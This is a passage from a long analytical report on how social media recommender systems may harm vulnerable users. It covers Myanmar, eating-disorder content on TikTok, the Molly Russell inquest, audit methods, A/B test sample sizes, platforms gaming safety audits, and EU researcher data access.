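The second claim is likely true, but the effect has been poorly measured. Facebook ranked posts by engagement, which tends to favour posts that come close to breaking its rules. But hateful posts could also reach people in other ways. The pages and accounts that Facebook removed in August 2018 had almost 12 million followers, who could have seen the army's posts in a chronological feed too. The New York Times reported that hundreds of military personnel had secretly run pages about celebrities and other popular subjects to build such audiences. In September 2017, chain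 messages on Facebook Messenger warned Buddhists of an attack by Muslims and Muslims of an attack by Buddhists. People forwarded these messages to one another without any ranking system being involved.

The third claim is the hardest to establish. Soldiers under orders did most of the killing, and their commanders had planned for it and did not need a feed to identify targets. Violence against the Rohingya is also much older than Facebook. Army campaigns drove around 200,000 of them into Bangladesh in 1978 and about 250,000 in the early 1990s. In 2012, when hardly anyone in Myanmar had internet access, riots in the same region displaced more than 100,000 people.

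Propaganda could still have contributed to the violence without directing the soldiers. Some local civilians took part in the attacks, and years of posts calling the Rohingya terrorists may have made them more willing to do so. Public hostility may also have made the generals confident that an atrocity would lose them little support at home. Both effects are hard to test because Facebook reached the whole country within a few years, leaving no comparable region without it.

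The evidence on cause and effect is better for Germany, though the violence there was far less deadly. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees. In weeks when anti-refugee posts were common on Facebook, attacks increased more in towns where more people used the platform than in otherwise similar towns. The link weakened when local internet faults or Facebook outages kept people off the platform. Outages have technical causes, so it is hard to attribute this pattern to hateful towns using Facebook more.

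The German study supports the claim that social media can turn existing hatred into attacks. But it measures the effect of access to Facebook as a whole, including groups, private messages and the ability to organise, so it cannot show how many attacks a different ranking would have prevented. For Myanmar, Facebook's own records of how people found each post could show how much of the hateful content reached them through recommendations. That would settle the second claim but not the third.

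## Severe harm to a vulnerable minority

When a viewer lingers on a video, a recommender offers more videos like it. A keen cook gets more recipes, but someone with an eating disorder may get hours of videos about dieting and thin bodies. The system records only that the person kept watching, not whether they enjoyed the video, compared themselves with the people in it or found it hard to look away.

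A recommender can severely harm vulnerable users even if it doesn't exaggerate anyone's interests. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian et al., 2025) measures how much a system amplifies a sensitive topic by dividing the topic's share of a user's recommendations by its share of the user's history, then subtracting one. If self-harm makes up 20% of what a person has watched and 20% of what the system recommends, amplification is zero, but those recommendations are still dangerous for someone with suicidal thoughts.

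Sometimes the danger comes from a combination of items. *The Users Aren't Alright* (Milton and Chancellor, 2022) describes how Amazon recommended two legal products together, although the combination is far more dangerous to a suicidal person than either product alone. Checking each product separately might not have revealed the problem.

### What people with eating disorders see on TikTok

In *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered in one month to 42 people with eating disorders, mostly anorexia, and 49 healthy people. The feeds of people with eating disorders delivered 146% more videos about appearance than those of healthy people, 335% more about dieting and 4,343% more that promoted eating disorders, according to figures from the study quoted in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating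 Disorders*. The last figure, a 44-fold difference, is possible only because healthy users saw very few such videos.

A later review, *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026), adds that people with eating disorders were only slightly more likely to engage actively with dieting videos, but much more likely to receive them. This suggests that TikTok was responding to passive signals such as viewing time. People with and without eating disorders spent about the same amount of time on TikTok, so total use would not have distinguished them.

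People who look for help with recovery may still be shown content that encourages eating disorders. Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026), in *Blurring the Boundaries*, examined 250 TikTok posts with recovery hashtags and found that half contained elements that encourage eating disorders, such as weight comparisons. Among 42 people with eating disorders, those who received more recovery videos in their feeds also received more videos promoting the illness, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation was still 0.81 after adjusting for how much each person used TikTok.

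These studies show that ill people get different feeds, but they don't show that the feeds made them ill. The last one found no link between recovery content and symptom severity, though 42 people are too few to detect a small or moderate link. In interviews for *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* (Parnell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025), young people described spirals of eating-disorder content, while adults interviewed for a study reported in Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* said their feeds had sometimes helped them.

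### How an average hides the harm

Suppose 100 million people use a feed. It slightly improves the well-being of 999 users in every 1,000, by 0.02 standard deviations, but lowers that of the remaining user by 2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to the bottom 2.3%.

| Users | Share | Change in well-being | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not harmed | 99.9% | +0.02 | +0.020 |
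| Harmed | 0.1% | −2 | −0.002 |
| All | 100% | | +0.018 |

The feed severely harms 100,000 people, yet an A/B test that measured average well-being would show a small improvement. Removing the harm altogether would raise the average by only 0.002 standard deviations. A trial would need nearly 4 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

The harm is easier to detect if researchers know which users are at risk. Suppose all the harmed users belong to an identifiable 1% of the population, such as people with a history of eating disorders. One in ten people in this subgroup would then be harmed, and removing the harm would raise the subgroup's average by 0.2 standard deviations. A trial with about 400 of these people in each arm could detect that difference.

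### The death of Molly Russell

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In the previous six months, she had saved, shared or liked 2,100 Instagram posts about depression, self-harm or suicide, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Deadly by Design* (2022). That is about 12 a day. She had saved, shared or liked about 16,300 posts in total, according to news reports from the inquest, so most were about other things.

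The inquest ended in September 2022. In his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, the senior coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly had died from self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". He found that the platforms' algorithms had led to "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which the platforms had selected without her requesting them. Some of this material romanticised self-harm, presented suicide as inevitable or discouraged people from talking to those who might help. In his view, the material had probably worsened her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

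*Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022), published by the family's solicitors, Leigh Day, reports that Meta's head of health and well-being, Elizabeth Lagone, called most of the Instagram posts safe but conceded that two had broken the company's rules. Pinterest's head of community operations, by contrast, admitted that his site had not been safe when Molly used it.

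The coroner had unusually detailed evidence, including the posts themselves and a psychiatric expert's testimony. But an inquest in England decides what probably happened and cannot rule on civil or criminal liability. A "more than minimal" contribution is also compatible with other causes, including the depression Molly already had. Walker named algorithms as one way the material reached her, but did not estimate how much of it she would have found through searches or the accounts she followed. A single case can establish that a person was harmed, but it cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

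### Meta's research on teenagers

Meta's own surveys give some idea of how common harm might be. The Wall Street Journal (2021) quoted a 2019 slide in which the company's researchers wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, replied for the company that the slide referred only to girls who already had body image issues. Of these girls, 22% said Instagram made them feel better about the problem and 45.5% said it made no difference, leaving about a third who said it made them feel worse. On the other 11 issues in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped them than said it harmed them.

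This correction is fair, but it doesn't remove the concern about a minority. The Journal had also reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States traced them to Instagram. Raychoudhury pointed out that this was only about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed, which is about 26 of 2,605 people. The same share of 10 million teenage users would be 100,000 people.

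That total is accurate only if the teenagers knew where their suicidal thoughts began. Meta said the research had not measured cause and effect, and that some of it came from focus groups with only 40 teenagers. The reassuring answers also rely on teenagers' own judgment of Instagram's effects, and a girl who says it eased her loneliness may be wrong.

Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters report, describes a later Meta study that surveyed 1,149 teenagers in the 2023–2024 school year and then examined samples of the posts they saw over three months. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5% of the posts focused on bodies or disordered eating, compared with 3.3% among the others. Meta's screening tools, designed to catch posts that break its rules, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content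 that Meta thought might not be appropriate for teenagers.

Meta's researchers wrote that they could not tell whether such posts made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers sought them out. Both could be true, since a teenager may look for these posts because she is unhappy, and the recommender may then keep supplying them after she would have stopped looking.

### How soon harmful videos appear

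Test accounts can show how a feed responds to a particular kind of behaviour. For the 2022 report *Deadly by Design*, campaigners created eight TikTok accounts with a stated age of 13. They watched each video about body image, mental health or eating disorders for ten seconds and liked it, and they immediately skipped everything else. The earliest suicide content appeared after 2.6 minutes and the earliest eating-disorder content after 8 minutes. The four accounts with "loseweight" in their usernames received 12 times as many videos about self-harm and suicide as the other four.

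The times come from the fastest accounts, and eight accounts are too few to attribute the 12-fold difference to the usernames with much confidence. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also did not separate videos that encouraged self-harm or eating disorders from those about recovery. Its widely quoted figure of one body-image or mental-health video every 39 seconds includes healthy weight-loss advice and beauty products. In The Independent's *TikTok ‘pushing harmful content into teenagers’ feeds’, study says*, TikTok objected that the test did not reflect "genuine behaviour or viewing experiences of real people". The test does not reflect how most teenagers use TikTok, but it was meant to imitate an unusual teenager.

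Amnesty International ran longer tests, without using likes, for *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025). A researcher opened three accounts in France, again as 13-year-olds, watched posts about sadness or mental health twice and skipped the rest. Depressive content dominated the accounts' feeds within an hour. Within three to four hours, the accounts received videos that romanticised suicide or gave information on methods. Piotr Sapiezynski, who analysed the tests, told Northeastern University that watching some videos and skipping others was enough to signal an interest.

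Three accounts are enough to show that this can happen but too few to give a reliable average. An earlier test in Kenya and the United States used more than 30 automated accounts, including some that showed no interest in mental health, for comparison. Amnesty International reported that after five to six hours, almost half the videos in the other accounts' feeds were about mental health and potentially harmful, about ten times the volume in the comparison accounts. The comparison makes this test more informative than those that report only how quickly the first harmful video appeared.

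*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) tested whether TikTok distinguishes users who express distress from users who look for help. In January 2026, the researchers ran 30 new accounts for a week. Half began with searches such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and half with searches such as "depression help". A language model determined how long each account watched each video. Some accounts watched mental health videos for longer, some skipped them and some watched every video for about seven seconds.

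Mental health videos soon made up about 45% of the feed for accounts that watched them for longer, or 18 of the 40 videos viewed each day. The share was 11–13% for accounts that skipped them and 16–20% for accounts that treated all videos alike. An account's first search made little difference to these shares. Accounts that watched for longer received more supportive than harmful videos if they had searched for help, and more harmful than supportive ones if their search had expressed distress. All groups continued to receive some potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm.

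Jamie and colleagues interpret the remaining 11–13% as a lasting effect of the first day's searches. But every account searched for mental health videos, so the experiment can't show how many TikTok gives a new user who never did. The labels are also unreliable. On a sample of 100 videos, the model scored 65 out of 100 at recognising harmful ones, on a measure that penalises both missed videos and false alarms. Comparisons between groups are more reliable than the totals, because the same labelling errors probably affect all groups.

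Similar problems appear on other platforms and with safety settings on. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), an audit of the Chinese video services Douyin and Kwai, found that merely viewing the comments on harmful videos of teenagers increased harmful recommendations by 50% within 24 hours. Of the comments on self-harm videos, 3.5% expressed an intention to imitate them. It also found that a crackdown in 2025 had reduced the prevalence of harmful videos by over 75%, so users' interests alone do not determine how much of this content they see. In Britain, People vs Big Tech's *TikTok parental controls fail to protect children* (2026) reports that four test accounts received posts glorifying suicide, self-harm and anorexia despite the app's Restricted Mode.

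### Evidence from whole populations

These accounts had no real users, so they can't show whether the videos harm mental health. That requires studying people, and some of the best evidence on whether social media affects mental health comes from Facebook's early years.

Facebook opened to US colleges one group at a time from February 2004. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin matched the opening dates at 775 colleges with student health surveys. They compared changes at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the estimated effect of losing a job. Because colleges joined at different times, a national trend is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers attribute the decline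 mainly to students comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

Surveys of teenagers have found weaker relationships. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on 355,358 adolescents in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019). Researchers can get different answers from the same survey by choosing different questions and adjustments, so Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of reasonable combinations. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. In one of the surveys, the negative relationship with well-being was almost as strong for regularly eating potatoes as for using digital technology.

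The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt object that this measure combines social media with television and other screen use. They put the correlation for girls' social media use alone at 0.15 to 0.20, which would explain 2–4% of the variation. Either figure could reflect unhappy teenagers spending more time online, and neither is a good measure of harm to a severely affected minority. In the example of 100 million users, if half of a population used the feed, surveys would show a correlation of about 0.01 between using it and *better* well-being.

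By following individuals, Patti Valkenburg and colleagues (2021) showed that adolescents can react differently to social media even when the average effect is near zero. They asked 387 Dutch adolescents about their social media use and self-esteem six times a day for three weeks, then estimated a separate effect for each person. The effect was close to zero for 88%, positive for 4% and negative for 8%. The negative effects were modest, and chance would produce some negative estimates even if nobody had been affected. A brief fall in self-esteem is also much less serious than an eating disorder.

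### Trials of quitting social media

A randomised trial can avoid the problem that unhappy people may use social media differently. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) published two large trials that paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. The comparison groups deactivated for only the first week. Among about 20,000 Facebook users, the longer deactivation improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. Among about 15,600 Instagram users, the improvement was 0.041 standard deviations and seemed to come mainly from women under 25.

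These averages are small, and the finding about young women was exploratory, so the researchers had not set out to test it. The participants were also adults, the trials took place during a tense political season, and Instagram users could switch to TikTok or another app.

In a smaller study in *JAMA Network Open*, Elombe Calvert and colleagues (2025) reported a larger effect. Symptoms of depression fell by about 25% among 295 young adults who cut down on social media for a week. But the participants had chosen to cut down, and the study had no randomised comparison group. Some may have improved because they expected to, or because they had joined the study at a bad time and would have recovered anyway.

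### The dispute over youth mental health

Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health since the early 2010s. In US government surveys, the share of high-school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021. The rise began as smartphones and Instagram spread, and several other English-speaking countries saw similar increases. Haidt adds that trials in which individuals quit social media may underestimate the harm, because a girl who quits alone loses touch with friends who are still online. If her whole school quit, pupils might meet in person more often.

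The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in *Nature*, replied that many researchers had looked for large effects and found no effects, small effects or mixed results. Where they do find a link, she argues, young people with existing problems often use social media more or differently. The timing is also weak evidence, since other things changed in the same years, including how often doctors screened teenagers for depression. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

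The trials have not settled the matter. Christopher Ferguson (2024) combined 27 experiments and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that the analysis included experiments lasting a day or less, in which people may miss their apps before they feel any benefit. The longer experiments, they added, did show improvement.

Odgers has the stronger case on what caused the national rise in teenage sadness, because the effects found in trials are too small to explain most of it and Haidt's argument about whole groups remains largely untested. That does not contradict the coroner's finding about Molly Russell or the concern about eating disorders, because a product can seriously harm a small number of teenagers without being the main cause of the national rise.

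### How much of the harm comes from ranking

Most of this evidence concerns social media as a whole, including messages, comparison with friends and lost sleep, rather than recommender systems alone. Facebook launched its News Feed only in September 2006, so students in the key period of the college study mostly visited one another's profiles. The harm that Braghieri and his co-authors found therefore did not depend on a ranking algorithm, and replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one might not prevent it.

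In the best-known experiment on ranking and emotion, Facebook changed the mix of emotional posts in 689,003 users' feeds for a week in 2012 without telling them. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. These effects were tiny, at most 0.02 standard deviations, although the historian Rebecca Lemov, in Harvard University's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, describes the experiment as turning a dial on users' minds. Facebook measured the words people wrote, not how they felt.

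The longer trial of alternative feeds by Stray and colleagues found no detectable effect on average well-being, which is evidence against a large effect on typical adults. But the trial altered feeds for political and social purposes and did not target content about self-harm or dieting.

Ranking might also do harm by encouraging compulsive use. The 2020 experiments found that it keeps people on Facebook and Instagram for longer, and some of that extra time is probably unwanted. Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) gave about 2,000 Americans payments or tools to limit their phone use, and estimated from the participants' behaviour that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. In a survey that Amnesty International commissioned in France, more than eight in ten people aged 13 to 25 said they spent too much time on social media. But no study has traced a ranking change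 through compulsive use to a diagnosed illness.

For eating disorders, what people watch seems to matter more than how long they watch. The participants with eating disorders found it harder to stop using TikTok than healthy people did, although their recorded use was about the same. In other experiments covered by the 2026 review of TikTok and eating disorders, young women felt worse about their bodies immediately after watching pro-anorexia or dieting videos. The few longer studies are inconclusive. One followed 229 Belgian girls for about nine months and found no effect of TikTok use on body image, but it was too small to detect changes within individuals.

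Time on TikTok is also a poor measure of exposure, because two teenagers who each watch for an hour may see entirely different videos. A better test would recruit people with eating disorders, remove dieting and body-focused videos from the feeds of half of them, and compare the two groups' symptoms several months later. If the effect were as large as in the invented example, a few hundred people in each group would be enough to detect it. Researchers' browser extensions don't work on the phones most teenagers use to watch, so a platform would probably have to run the trial or allow researchers to run it.

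## Detecting harm that no single user can see

In 1961, doctors linked the drug thalidomide to birth defects after seeing a few babies with limb deformities, because such deformities were otherwise very rare. No one could tell from a few cases that a ranking system had made a common problem slightly more common.

Suppose 10% of people have trouble sleeping in a given year, and a change to a feed raises the number of cases by 2%. A doctor with 2,000 patients would see 204 cases instead of 200. Chance alone typically moves that number by about 13 from year to year, so four more would not stand out. Nothing would distinguish those four patients from the rest. They might blame work or a noisy street, and they couldn't know how they would have slept under the old ranking. In a country of 60 million people, the same change would cause 120,000 extra cases. National statistics could show the rise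 but not its cause, because working hours, rents and many other things change at the same time.

Incident reports depend on someone noticing an event and connecting it with the service. Users complained about the violent videos on Instagram because the gore was obviously not an ordinary recommendation. But when Facebook's downranking failed, an individual user could not tell that certain accounts were getting more views than before.

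### How many users a test needs

An A/B test can detect a rise that no individual would notice, provided the groups are big enough. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives a widely used rule of thumb:

*n* ≈ 16*σ*² ÷ *δ*²

Here *n* is the number of people in each group, *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome and *δ* is the smallest difference the test should detect. For an event that happens to a share *p* of users, *σ*² equals *p*(1 − *p*). The number 16 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% risk of a false alarm, which contributes 1.96 standard errors, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which contributes 0.84. Twice the square of their sum is 15.7, which rounds to 16.

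In the earlier example of a rare outcome, the event affected 1 user in 10,000 and a new ranking raised that rate by 10%. Then *p* is 0.0001, *δ* is 0.00001, and:

*n* ≈ 16 × 0.0001 × 0.9999 ÷ 0.00001² ≈ 16 million people per group

| Users affected before the change | People needed per group to detect a 10% rise |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 14,400 |
| 1 in 100 | 158,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16 million |
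| 1 in 100,000 | 160 million |

Detecting a 5% rise instead would take four times as many people, or 32 million. Only the operator can assign different rankings to that many people. For comparison, the six-month trial of alternative feeds by Stray and colleagues had 9,386 participants.

Operators face limits too. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from industry. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and the experiments compete for users, which limits the size of each one.

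### What a large enough test still misses

A test with 16 million people per group works only if the company knows which of them suffered the event, and click records don't show illness or lost sleep. Companies can ask users directly, but surveys have not solved the problem. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on an earlier industry workshop. Participants had found that ranking changes can alter how many users report experiences such as harassment, but seldom shift well-being or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to measure. Either ranking has little effect on well-being, or the experiments are too small and short to detect the effect.

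Most industry experiments last two weeks or less. Sigerson and colleagues report that a ranking change on social media takes about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on the number of daily visitors. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test measures less than 30% of the eventual effect.

Short tests usually get the direction of an effect right. Netflix examined 200 experiments and found that in 95% of them, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months. But the workshop participants named changes to content quality, which are the changes that matter most for safety, as one of the main exceptions. When YouTube downranked videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of the comparison group. A company that stopped the test at three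 weeks would have concluded that the change reduced watch time. All these results concern business measures such as visits and watch time, so they don't show how often short tests get the direction of a health effect wrong.

A recommender can also keep learning from a change after the change has ended. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign on a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities urged people to go to bed, but only for a randomly chosen group. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and remained higher for several weeks afterwards. The researchers think the system had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they wanted, and that it kept recommending similar videos once the campaign revealed this interest. A test that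 ended with the campaign would have detected the initial rise but missed its persistence.

Spillover between users is harder to remove. *A Simple Model to Estimate Sharing Effects in Social Networks* (2024) points out that it also extends beyond the test groups, because people share posts with users outside the experiment. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) shares Haidt's objection that when participants in a trial quit social media, their friends stay online. These trials also measure the effects of quitting after years of use, and quitting may not undo the effects of having joined. For example, a teenager who learned to compare herself with others online may keep doing so during three weeks away.

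Felton recommends cluster-randomised trials, which assign everyone in a group, such as a school or town, to the same condition. These trials capture more of the spillover but need more people, because members of a group resemble one another. The required number is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation between two of its members. With towns of 100,000 people and a correlation of only 0.0001, the factor is 11, so the required number rises from 16 million people to 176 million.

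### Holdout groups

A company can measure slow effects by keeping a holdout group, a random share of users who go without a new feature for months or years. Facebook gave one such group a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that demote clickbait and other poor content. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more items. After two years, they were less active than other users, as Sigerson and colleagues recount.

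Twitter kept 1% of its users on a chronological feed when it introduced ranking in 2016. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a larger sample of users who had the ranked feed. The paper defined amplification as how much more likely a user was to see a set of tweets with ranking than without it. If 3% of users with the ranked feed see a party's tweets and 2% of users with the chronological feed do, amplification is 50%.

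In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Britain, amplification was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. But when the researchers measured each politician separately, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. A party's total reach grows more if ranking shows each member's tweets to different new people than if it shows them all to the same new people. An auditor who examined only individual accounts would have missed the difference between parties.

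People in Twitter's holdout group still saw tweets that users with ranked feeds had passed on, so Huszár and colleagues expect their figures to understate the true effect. Twitter also used the experiment's results to improve its ranking, so the system under test kept changing. Cunningham and colleagues add that long-running comparisons with chronological feeds have measured only effects on viewers, leaving out any effect on what creators post.

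Group size also limits what a holdout can detect. For an event that affects 1 user in 10,000, groups as large as Twitter's could reliably detect a rise only if it were roughly a quarter or more. According to *SQR*, a 2018 paper on how to run online experiments, companies left most holdouts running for a long time and ended them without learning anything. A holdout that tests a safety feature also leaves some users without it for as long as the test runs.

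### Prevalence

Companies also track prevalence, the share of views that go to content their rules prohibit. Cunningham and colleagues list it among the measures companies use as overall goals. Prevalence counts views rather than posts because a prohibited post that nobody sees does little damage. A company can estimate it by having reviewers label a random sample of views. If reviewers find 50 violations in 100,000 views, prevalence is about 0.05%, with a margin of error of 0.014 percentage points.

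This average doesn't show who saw the content. A prevalence of 0.05% could mean that one in every 2,000 posts each person sees is prohibited, or that one person in 2,000 sees only prohibited posts. Prevalence can also fall while the harm stays the same. Suppose that 5 million of 10 billion daily views go to prohibited posts. If people start watching more cookery videos and total views rise to 12.5 billion, prevalence drops from 0.05% to 0.04%, although prohibited posts still get 5 million views.

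The prevalence figure excludes harmful content that the rules allow, so a teenager's feed of permitted dieting videos adds nothing to it. In the study of vaccine headlines on Facebook, nearly all of the estimated effect came from links that no fact-checker had flagged.

### Test accounts, donated data and browser extensions

Outsiders can't run a platform's A/B tests, so they study what the system shows. An auditor using test accounts controls everything each account does and can vary one behaviour at a time. Jamie and colleagues used this method to show that TikTok serves far more mental health videos to accounts that linger on them than to accounts that skip them. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* relays the common criticism that automated audits cannot demonstrate amplification unless they consider users' own behaviour.

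Donated data come from real people, who can request their records from a platform and pass them to researchers. These records can reveal differences between groups of users. Griffiths and colleagues, for example, used them to compare TikTok users with and without eating disorders. But the donors are volunteers, and the files don't show which videos the system considered and rejected.

On a desktop computer, a browser extension can collect two feeds for the same person at the same time, which rules out differences in taste between groups as an explanation for any difference between the feeds. Milli and colleagues used this method to show that posts in Twitter's ranked timeline expressed more anger than those in the chronological one.

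These three studies each covered fewer than 1,000 people or accounts, enough to describe what a system recommends to certain kinds of user but far too few to count outcomes that affect 1 person in 10,000.

### Where the trail leaves X's code

Researchers who study a feed from outside can see what the system did but not which component did it. They could find out by reading the source code, but they seldom get access to it. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 auditing studies, only one of which had inspected source code, and that one did not examine a recommender system.

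X's September 2025 release has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from beginning to end. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it. They also checked whether the current timeline still used each piece of code. Old files from 2023 contained 36 references to settings that no longer exist, including one that let posts by verified authors bypass a filter. Without this check, an auditor could have reported a privilege that the released system no longer grants.

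They sorted components by how much an outsider can learn about them:

| What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|
| The rule and its settings | Posts must be less than 48 hours old |
| The rule, but not the setting in use | The factor that lowers the scores of posts by strangers |
| Only a request to an outside system | Grok's labels for each post |
| Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

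The published code is missing information at 13 points, including both ranking models, the values of the 30 weights, the instructions behind Grok's labels and the process that selects evergreen posts. These missing parts determine most of what a user sees.

The audit still raised specific questions. The 2025 code no longer multiplies paying subscribers' scores, but the ranking model still receives data on whether an author has a paid badge, and nobody outside X knows how much this affects ranking. Grok can also label a post's politics as left, right or neutral. A comment in the code describes this label as a metric that does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. However, the system can log how many posts with each label it served to a particular user. This logging is off by default, and the code does not show whether X has turned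 it on.

The audit does not cover the version X rewrote in January 2026. X later published working weights, which shows that a company can fill some of these gaps. Grok's labels would be hard to audit even with full disclosure, because a language model may label the same post differently when run again.

### Averaging 151 audits

Each audit tests a few topics on one or two platforms. To get a general figure, *8% - 10% of algorithmic recommendations are ‘bad’* (Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) combined 151 audits from 33 studies of YouTube, search engines, Twitter, Facebook, TikTok and other services. It counted a recommendation as bad if it was potentially harmful, such as a conspiracy video or content unsafe for children.

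On average, 10.1% of recommendations were bad (8.9% without three extreme audits), and the median was 5.9%. In a smaller set of audits that also counted protective recommendations, such as accurate information about vaccines, these made up about 24%. Bad recommendations were more common when a test began with bad content (10.5%) than when it began with good content (3.3%), after the researchers set aside four audits from a study of children's channels.

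The 8–10% is an average across audits, not the share of harmful items in an ordinary feed. It gives each audit equal weight, however many people use the feature tested, and some auditors deliberately searched for phrases such as "flat earth". The highest rate, 94.9%, came from a 2016 study that started from videos unsuitable for children and recorded what YouTube Kids recommended next. More than half of the audits (86) concerned YouTube.

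Hilbert and colleagues found no significant difference between platforms or between types of risk, and they use this to justify pooling them. But with only 13 audits each for Facebook and TikTok, they could easily have missed a real difference. The categories are also very broad. "Bad" covers both discriminatory job advertisements and posts about self-harm, while "good" includes children's videos that YouTube recommended after other children's videos.

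The researchers compare their result with food safety, where US regulators tolerate defects such as mould in about 7% of samples. They acknowledge that they measured potential rather than actual harm. Food regulators know roughly how often contaminated food makes people ill, but no comparable figure exists for bad recommendations.

### Passing an audit without reducing harm

Goodhart's law applies to audits too, and teams inside platforms are already tempted to improve a number in the easiest way available. Sigerson and colleagues quote a workshop participant who gave the example of a team that is judged on how many users are active seven days after a change and starts sending notifications every seven days.

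*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) analyses how a platform could game a safety audit. Suppose an auditor's software scores each item from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and the platform passes if the average score of the items it shows stays below a limit. A harmful video might score 0.95 with its original caption and 0.15 with a blander one. By using the blander caption, the platform lowers its average score, although viewers still watch the same video.

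Under their proposed defence, the "semantic envelope", the auditor publishes groups of versions with the same meaning and gives every version the highest score in its group. Both versions of the video then count as 0.95, so changing the caption doesn't lower the score. Burnat and Davidson tested this on an invented catalogue of four harmless items and three harmful ones, with two versions of each harmful item. They calculated which mix of items a profit-seeking platform would show under each limit.

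| Highest average score allowed | Harmful share if each version has its own score | Harmful share with the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 1.2% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 7.4% |

With separate scores, the platform passed the strictest of these limits while showing only harmful content. The envelope also provides a guarantee:

harmful share ≤ audit score ÷ *α*

Here *α* is the lowest group score among the harmful groups. In this catalogue it is 0.85, so a platform that passes with a score of 0.20 can show at most 23.5% harmful content, whatever mix it chooses.

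The guarantee fails if the software does not recognise some kind of harm. If every version of one harmful item scores 0.05 or less, the formula gives a ceiling of 400%, which rules out nothing. This is a realistic worry because Meta's screening tools missed a lot of sensitive content in its own study of teenagers. Someone also has to decide which versions mean the same thing, and a single wrong decision could let a platform concentrate on the misclassified item. Burnat and Davidson exclude platforms that invent new versions or influence the audit's rules, and did not test the method on a real service.

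A platform could also cheat by recognising test accounts and showing them a cleaner feed. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, installing software that cut emissions during official tests. Comparing what test accounts are shown with data from real users would make this cheating harder to hide.

### Researchers' access to platform data

The EU's Digital Services Act sets extra duties for online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 lets approved researchers obtain non-public data from these platforms to study systemic risks, meaning risks to society such as threats to public health or elections.

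A researcher applies to a national regulator, usually in the country where the platform has its European base, which for many of the largest platforms is Ireland. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that releasing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it does, it must propose an alternative. The detailed rules for this procedure took effect in October 2025. A separate part of Article 40 covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts.

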